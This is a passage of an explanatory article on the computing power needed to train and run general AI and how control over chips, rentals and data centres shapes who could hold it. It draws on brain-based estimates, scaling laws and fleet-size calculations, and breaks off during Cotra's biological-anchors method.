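# How much compute general AI needs, and who would control it

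## What is compute, and why would it decide who controls general AI?

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems, and the word can also mean the chips that supply it. Compute affects who controls general AI because the more compute it needs, the fewer organisations can have it, and the easier those organisations are to find.

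Researchers disagree about what would count as general AI (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities that psychologists already test in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear way to measure general intelligence, and so proposes a different breakdown of human cognition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that machines met some older definitions several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first systems to master language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on a simple query. On his view, using compute efficiently is part of what makes a system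 intelligent. In September 2026, after ChatGPT developer OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the largest AI chip maker, Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no generally accepted test exists.

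The dates vary with the definitions and with how fast people expect AI to speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, based mainly on an outside estimate that the developer Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports a slower forecast from the researcher Ege Erdil, who gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both forecasts are for AI more capable than general AI as defined above, so both imply that general AI would arrive somewhat sooner.

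### Units and a worked example

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a single multiplication. Total FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre.

Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words into which the text is cut. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule to count the compute in its own runs. For a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's engineers calculated those two numbers for a similar budget, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

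Chip speed is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training, but notes that this is with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros that sit in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity the speed halves, as the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains, so the peak for ordinary training is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

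No run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into the model's arithmetic. Meta got 38–43% from up to 16,384 H100s. At 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s works out as follows:

- one chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s
- 100,000 chips: 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- time: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

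Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips would take almost five months to do that much computation.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. The *Beam* engineers reached a steady 21%, and at that rate the 29 days would become 55. But they used Nvidia's newer B300, which has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 21% of that is still more work per second than an H100 does at 40%.

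Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100e. The 29-day calculation uses peak 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit speed, so H100e figures don't convert exactly into training days. The unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. It counts as only about 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that it is arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model.

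### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce one model. Experiment compute is used for research runs other than the final training of a released model, including small trials, tests of ideas that are later abandoned, and training of models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run a finished model each time it answers a question or carries out a task.

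The final training run, which public argument tends to focus on, is a small part of what developers spend on compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does. These totals also exclude inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final runs took the same share of research spending that year as in 2024, they accounted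 for roughly a twentieth of the company's total compute spending.

The split matters for control because different people bear the three costs. Whoever reaches general AI first must pay for the experiments. An imitator can skip many of them by reading what the leader publishes or by training on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their figures and found only a hint. MiniMax, which by Anthropic's account extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude, put a larger share into final training runs, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Someone who obtains a copy of the finished model pays only for inference.

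### Why more compute gives better models

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a text, and the pretraining loss measures how bad their predictions are. A model with more parameters can capture subtler patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn, but increasing either takes more FLOP. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to real training runs, that relates compute to loss. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, but the curve flattens, so each further reduction takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

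Meta, for example, used such a curve to decide how large to make Llama 3. Its engineers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. At each budget they tried several sizes to find the one with the lowest loss, because a larger model can learn more from its text but can be trained on less of it for the same compute. The best amount of text grew roughly as compute to the power 0.53, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.4 times the text and three times the parameters. The engineers extrapolated this trend to a budget 3,800 times that of their largest trial and built the final model at nearly the size it predicted.

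A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, so the researchers also linked the loss on correct exam answers to the exam score. The combined forecast slightly underestimated the full model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of test questions. This is good evidence that a developer can predictably improve a model by using more compute. It is much weaker evidence about general AI, because nobody knows what loss or exam score would correspond to it. The curve also applies to only one method and one body of data, and a better method reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP. Still, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance.

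### What sets chips apart from ideas and data

Progress in AI also depends on ideas and data, but these are hard to control because they can be copied in full. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace the best human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Chips are easier to control because each can do only one job at a time, and stealing 100,000 of them would require physically moving them all.

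A developer with too few chips can't make up for the shortage by training for longer either. On 1,000 H100s, the run in the worked example would take about eight years, and its methods would be long out of date by the end. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum for a training run. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need at least about 8,000 H100s to do 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

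An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. The 29-day run takes 69 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, renting the chips would cost $100 million to $210 million, not counting experiments. Leading companies now spend far more than that. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City.

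Chip sales can also be tracked through company records. A handful of companies sell the chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its analysts estimate the totals from financial reports and company disclosures. The estimates are rougher where someone has a reason to hide chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added up four sources of compute for China: about 460,000 H100e bought legally from abroad, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 made at home and just over a million used remotely in foreign data centres. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, was almost the same. For smuggled chips alone, however, the top of the range is about seven times the bottom. An outsider can estimate how much compute a country has to within a factor of two or three.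 That is far better than anyone could do for ideas, but not precise enough to rule out a hidden cluster of 8,000 chips.

### Large needs and small needs

If general AI needs vast compute, only a few companies and states can build it, and their data centres are too big and use too much power to conceal. Governments can inspect them, or attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size. But those few companies and states would have an ability that nobody else could match, and they might become too powerful for competitors, customers or even their own governments to restrain.

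If general AI instead needs little compute, it will spread to many companies, universities, states and individuals. No one will be able to dominate the rest simply by owning the only machines that can run it. But it will also be impossible to monitor everyone who has it, and some will use it to do harm.

So the amount of compute general AI needs trades one danger against another, and much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which danger is worse. The outcome will probably be a mixture. General AI could take a lot of compute to train but little to run, in which case few could make it, and its spread would depend on whether others obtained copies of the model. The compute required also falls as methods improve, so a few groups might have general AI first and many later, and the length of that interval would matter a great deal. Even if the requirement is low, a laboratory that can run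 a million copies of a model would have far more power than one that can run a thousand.

Scarcity does not guarantee oversight, either. It keeps the number of compute holders small enough to monitor, but someone with the authority and the will must still monitor them.

### Four kinds of control

A company can control compute by owning AI chips or by renting them. An owner decides who may use its chips and can end a lease when the contract allows. Five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A tenant decides what to run on the chips for as long as the lease lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Some companies that rent out chips also compete with their tenants. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

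Deciding what to train a model to do is a separate power. Training determines whose instructions the model follows and what it refuses, and every copy keeps that behavior no matter who owns the chips it runs on. A company that rents out chips can switch off a customer's model, but that doesn't let it redesign the model. Google has all of these powers because its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains models on chips that Google owns.

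The state where a data centre stands has legal authority over it and can inspect, restrict or shut it. A foreign state may also have some control through the supply of chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report in The Verge that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules. The rules target Chinese companies that use data centres abroad. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's count of such use is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with the American cloud company Oracle. A Chinese company can choose what to run there, but the buildings are subject to Malaysian law, and the United States can influence whether more chips arrive.

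## How much compute would it take to run a human-level AI, and how many copies could run at once?

The amount of compute needed to run one copy of a general AI determines how small a group could use it and how many copies a company could run on the chips it has. Some researchers estimate this amount from the human brain, which already does everything a general AI would have to do, and others estimate it from existing language models. Their estimates range from less than one gaming PC to hundreds of data-centre chips per copy.

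### Estimates from the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based early forecasts of human-level AI partly on when computers would match the brain's processing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to emulate a brain in software. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such estimates, lists theirs as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the emulation includes. A general AI could need far less, because it would only have to do the brain's work, not copy its cells. Eric Drexler compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the neural tissue that does similar tasks, and in 2018 estimated less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

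*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough study of the question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

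Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the work done by the brain's parts. Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. The main calculation is a multiplication:

- synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- spikes per second arriving at each: 0.1 to 1
- spikes through synapses per second: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵
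- FLOP to model the effect of each spike: 1 to 100
- total: 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and the upper figure of 100 allows for complications. Modelling each neuron's "decision" to fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. With about 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for spikes.

Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns. Carlsmith's best guess is that it also takes no more than 100 FLOP per spike. Energy use is some evidence for this. Ordinary signalling uses over half of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, so learning would less than double the total if computation roughly follows energy use. Carlsmith adds almost no compute for the brain's other chemical signals, since most are slow and affect whole groups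 of cells at once. A nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet of one kind of signalling molecule.

The range could still be wrong in either direction. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, even one FLOP per update adds up to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. One very detailed neural-network model of a neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But less compute might be enough, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

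The functional method starts with the compute a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses the example of EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels pictures. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the program is not as good as a person, then assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these adjustments "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

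Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, vary even more widely. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina does more than that. Neural networks that predict its actual output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would mean 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

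Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle, the physical rule that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Many of the experts were confident that the true requirement is well below this figure, though it isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute with anything like FLOP.

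The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. A loose estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the brain at or below the level of a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. One H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at the central estimate a single chip could do a brain's work. If the tasks required 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would take a hundred chips.

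These figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough, which is often the main difficulty. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. The methods agree less than their overlapping ranges suggest, because most contain at least one guess that could be off by a factor of 100. The methods provide better evidence against very large compute requirements than for any particular number.

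### Could one gaming PC be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even an H100 is more than a general AI would need. Byrnes considers an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a higher bar than general AI. The estimate assumes developers have had about three years since the method became widely known to make it efficient. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such an AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

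Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's multiplication but uses lower values. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, prefers a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second, and allows one FLOP per spike. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. Byrnes compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Skipping the simulation might reduce the compute by another factor of 100, though Byrnes admits to having no derivation for that number. Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run a human-level AI. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, slightly less than that bound.

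The PC would also have to store what the AI knows and read it quickly. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses held even one byte, that would be 100 terabytes, far too much for a gaming PC. Byrnes thinks the brain stores much less. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to hold the same kind of knowledge as language models, such as vocabulary and facts. Based on the size of those models, Byrnes guesses that this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would store about as much. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of this 100 times a second.

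Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, disputed this in the comments on the post. Graphics cards reach their peak speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, and Cannell estimates that running them in dense form would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A single copy would also need to fetch about one byte from memory for every FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is about 100 times what the card can deliver. Cannell thinks compressing the knowledge doesn't help, because a compact network has to do more work to use what it stores.

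Byrnes replied that if this were so, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact language model does, but roughly estimated that it gets less. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one forward and backward pass, while the brain's language areas would use about ten times that in the 0.3 seconds a thought takes. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought, which is hard to test. Byrnes lowered the two probabilities slightly after Cannell criticized a draft.

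In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit on the brain's stored knowledge from 10 to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which alone could take 3 gigabytes or more. Byrnes also conceded that a learning system may need much more capacity than the knowledge it ends up with, because it has to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be wrong. Byrnes left the 75% and 85% estimates unchanged. But the correction leaves the memory argument with much less margin, because 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, and even if it did, the card could read it only ten times a second.

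Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with sheer scale. This fairly describes how AI has developed so far. Byrnes's estimate is for an algorithm that nobody has yet, so it is a better guide to how much compute running general AI could eventually take than to how much the first one will need. If the estimate is right, general AI will eventually run on hardware too common for any government to track, and small groups will have it too.

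Other forecasts that Byrnes reports differ far more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for this, and notes that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, which is about 300 H100s at peak speed. The Metaculus question required much less intelligence than von Neumann's. Byrnes suggests that a huge version of today's language models might meet that requirement by brute force, which would help explain why the forecasters expected such a large machine.

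### What today's models cost to run

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At ten tokens a second, the model would need 10¹² to 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below even the lowest mechanistic estimate for the brain.

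Newer models may be larger, but their training compute roughly limits their size. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. By the six-FLOP rule for training, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at Llama 3's ratio of about 41 tokens per parameter would have about 640 billion active parameters. It would use 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per token, roughly twice the top estimate for GPT-5. Anthropic's largest models may exceed this, because the disclosure covers only most of the year's models.

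Counting FLOP understates the chip time needed to run a model, because chips usually spend more time reading memory than calculating. A chip has to read every active parameter to produce each token. An H100 can hold about 90 gigabytes and read about 3.6 terabytes a second, according to Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. If it runs one copy of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading them takes about 19 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed, so the chip's arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

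Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for many users. The gains eventually run out because the chip also has to store and read a separate working memory for each conversation, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed.

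Batching gives large operators an advantage that FLOP estimates don't show. A data centre with thousands of requests can share each reading of the parameters among hundreds of copies, but for someone running a single copy at home, each reading serves only that copy. Cannell's objection about memory therefore applies much more strongly to a gaming PC than to a data centre. Even if both could run a general AI, the data centre would probably get more work out of each chip.

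Long reasoning also raises the cost, because current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer and every token adds to the bill. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour. In tests by the AI evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used more than that, 100,000 to 1 million tokens, on software tasks that take a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that comes to $1 to $10, still much less than the $50 to $100 that an hour of a software engineer's time might cost.

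### How many copies could run on one company's chips?

Suppose a developer has 1.7 million H100e. That is realistic for one of the largest developers, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI already had about 1.1 million in autumn 2025. The number of copies depends on several assumptions:

- All the chips run copies, with none left for training or experiments.
- Each H100e does 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, about an eighth of its 8-bit peak. This follows from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's 480,000 H100e for running models did about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The whole fleet then does 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
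- The chips produce tokens at the rate Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, which was 19 trillion a day on 480,000 H100e. On 1.7 million that becomes 67 trillion.
- Copies work around the clock, so each one does as much as three people working eight-hour days.

| Basis of the estimate | Copies at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10¹³ FLOP/s | 41 million | 120 million |
| Brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 410,000 | 1.2 million |
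| Brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4,100 | 12,000 |
| Tokens, at the human rate of 240,000 per working day | 93 million | 280 million |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million per working day | 2.8 to 28 million | 8.4 to 84 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and estimated that OpenAI's actual fleet is equivalent to 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaling the fleet up to 1.7 million H100e raises the central estimate to 25 million. A rougher calculation from prices gives a similar result. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 does about as much as an hour of expert labour, which would make 1.7 million chips equal to about 10 million full-time workers.

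The token estimates of how many copies could run are well above the central brain estimate, because GPT-5 seems to use only between about 4 × 10¹² and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each worker it replaces. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain. That figure may be too high for office work, but the comparison also favours the models, because both token methods count only tasks that current models can do. The brain also sees, controls a body and learns new skills as it goes. A general AI that did all the work of a human expert might need more parameters or much longer reasoning, and either would reduce the number of copies.

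Falling costs, however, increase the number of copies that can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. A model as capable as GPT-5 should therefore be much cheaper to run now than when Epoch AI made its count. Developers have used some of those savings to offer more capable models instead of more copies of the same one, so the number of copies of the most capable models has probably grown more slowly.

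If a general AI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one company could run the equivalent of 12,000 extra workers, the lowest number in the table. That would still more than double the combined workforce of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. In the economy as a whole, 12,000 extra workers would hardly be noticeable, and even 25 million is under 1% of the world's workers. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the company uses its copies for. A developer that put them all to work on AI research could speed up its own progress long before it had enough copies to replace most other workers.

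### Copies, speed and competing uses

A company would use only part of its compute to run copies. In a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research, Dean forecast in detail how a leading developer would divide its compute. In the scenario, the leading developer has about 15 million H100e at the end of 2027.

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
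| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 4% |

The AI researchers get only 6% of the compute because they would soon have more ideas than they could test. Past some point, another copy is worth less to the company than another experiment. A developer with enough chips for millions of copies therefore might not run that many, and a company could move ahead of a rival with the same number of copies if it had more compute for experiments.

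Dean estimates the number of copies from memory speed, which avoids relying on peak FLOP. The estimate assumes a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a read speed of 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. Setting aside some memory for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for the KV caches of about 440 conversations. To generate one token for every conversation, the chip must read all 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand of these chips would run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

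The company could also run fewer, faster copies. If it spreads the model across each set of ten chips and serves only ten conversations per set at a time, each copy can write 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies. Each copy is 30 times as fast, while total output falls to about a fifteenth of what it was. That might be worthwhile for problems in which each step depends on the last, because adding copies doesn't speed up such work.

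Dean's table gives an average of 600,000 copies for the last quarter of 2027, each running at 430 tokens a second, about 50 times the pace of human thought. At that speed, a copy could do a year's thinking in about a week. Dean's summary gives about a million copies at the same speed by the end of the year. Both estimates assume that better methods shrink the model from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027, even as it becomes more capable.

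Dean's forecast for chips was fairly close. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and the actual stock passed 15 million by January 2026. The forecast for model size looks much too high. Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, about 40 times what Kaplan gives as the upper limit for most of the year's Claude models. If capable models stay smaller than Dean assumed, the same chips could run more copies of them.

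The division of compute is the weakest part of the forecast, and Dean presents it as a best guess. Dean assigns 4% of compute to experiments in 2024 and 40% to training. The 4% looks too low, even though the training share includes more than final runs, because Denain and Wu found that final runs were a small part of OpenAI's research spending that year.

### Whose chips would the copies run on?

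Estimates of how many copies would exist at first often start from the compute used in training, because a developer can use the same chips to run the model afterwards. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this method to GPT-4, which took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

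The same method gives much larger numbers for future systems. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about the largest that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, would need 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s if it lasted 100 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, the same chips could run 23 million general AIs. Other versions assume that compute per token stays at today's level or rises with the size of the model, or start from the number of tokens each chip can generate. Most results are equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals.

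The estimated number of copies is very sensitive to the assumptions. Across one large set of these calculations, for start dates up to 2040, the average was 2.8 billion copies, but leaving out the ten highest and ten lowest results reduced it to 61 million. All of the estimates also depend on how much human thinking a token represents. If a general AI had to write 1,000 tokens where a person thinks one, the number of human equivalents would be 1,000 times smaller.

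However, the number of copies may depend on more than the developer's own chips. Byrnes points out that once someone has the algorithm for general AI, it could run almost at once on chips that already exist all over the world. A company whose AI could do any remote job could turn rented compute directly into revenue, so it could outbid every other customer. If two companies had general AI, they would bid against each other, and the cloud provider's chips would run general AI whichever won. A thief with a copy of the model, or a rival that had worked out the same method, could also rent chips. Byrnes would therefore estimate the number of copies by dividing all the world's compute, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

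The world had 15 million H100e in January 2026, not counting home computers. At the same useful speed as before, they could run 36 million copies if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 3.6 million at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. If a developer with 1.7 million H100e, as in the earlier example, could rent the whole stock, it could run about nine times as many copies as on its own chips.

This would take time, because existing contracts tie up much of the world's compute and customers would have to decide to buy the AI's work before the developer could pay for more chips. A company or government worried about theft might also refuse to put the model on machines it didn't own. Byrnes expects these limits to matter little in the end, while others think the first developer could keep general AI on its own chips for a substantial period. During that period, the number of copies would depend on the compute the developer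 already had, and afterwards mainly on how much it could rent, which cloud providers would influence.

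## How much compute would it take to train general AI?

Training a general AI would take far more compute than running one copy of it. Researchers have tried to estimate how much by looking at human brains, evolution and the way language models improve with scale. Their central estimates run from about 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. By comparison, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

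### The biological anchors

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many copies of a general AI would probably do that, so her estimates are also a rough guide to general AI. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods by comparing the task with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

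The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years) does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, learned from as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Babies may also be born with some useful knowledge that a model would have to learn.

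The largest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra put most weight on the three neural network anchors, which assume a model somewhat larger than the brain and estimate how much training it would need. The training compute is the number of training examples times the length of each example times the compute the model uses per second of experience. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next token gets feedback at once, while a model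 that learns to run a company might not get any for years.

Cotra illustrates the method with a small model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. It has 3 billion parameters, and each example is an hour of play:

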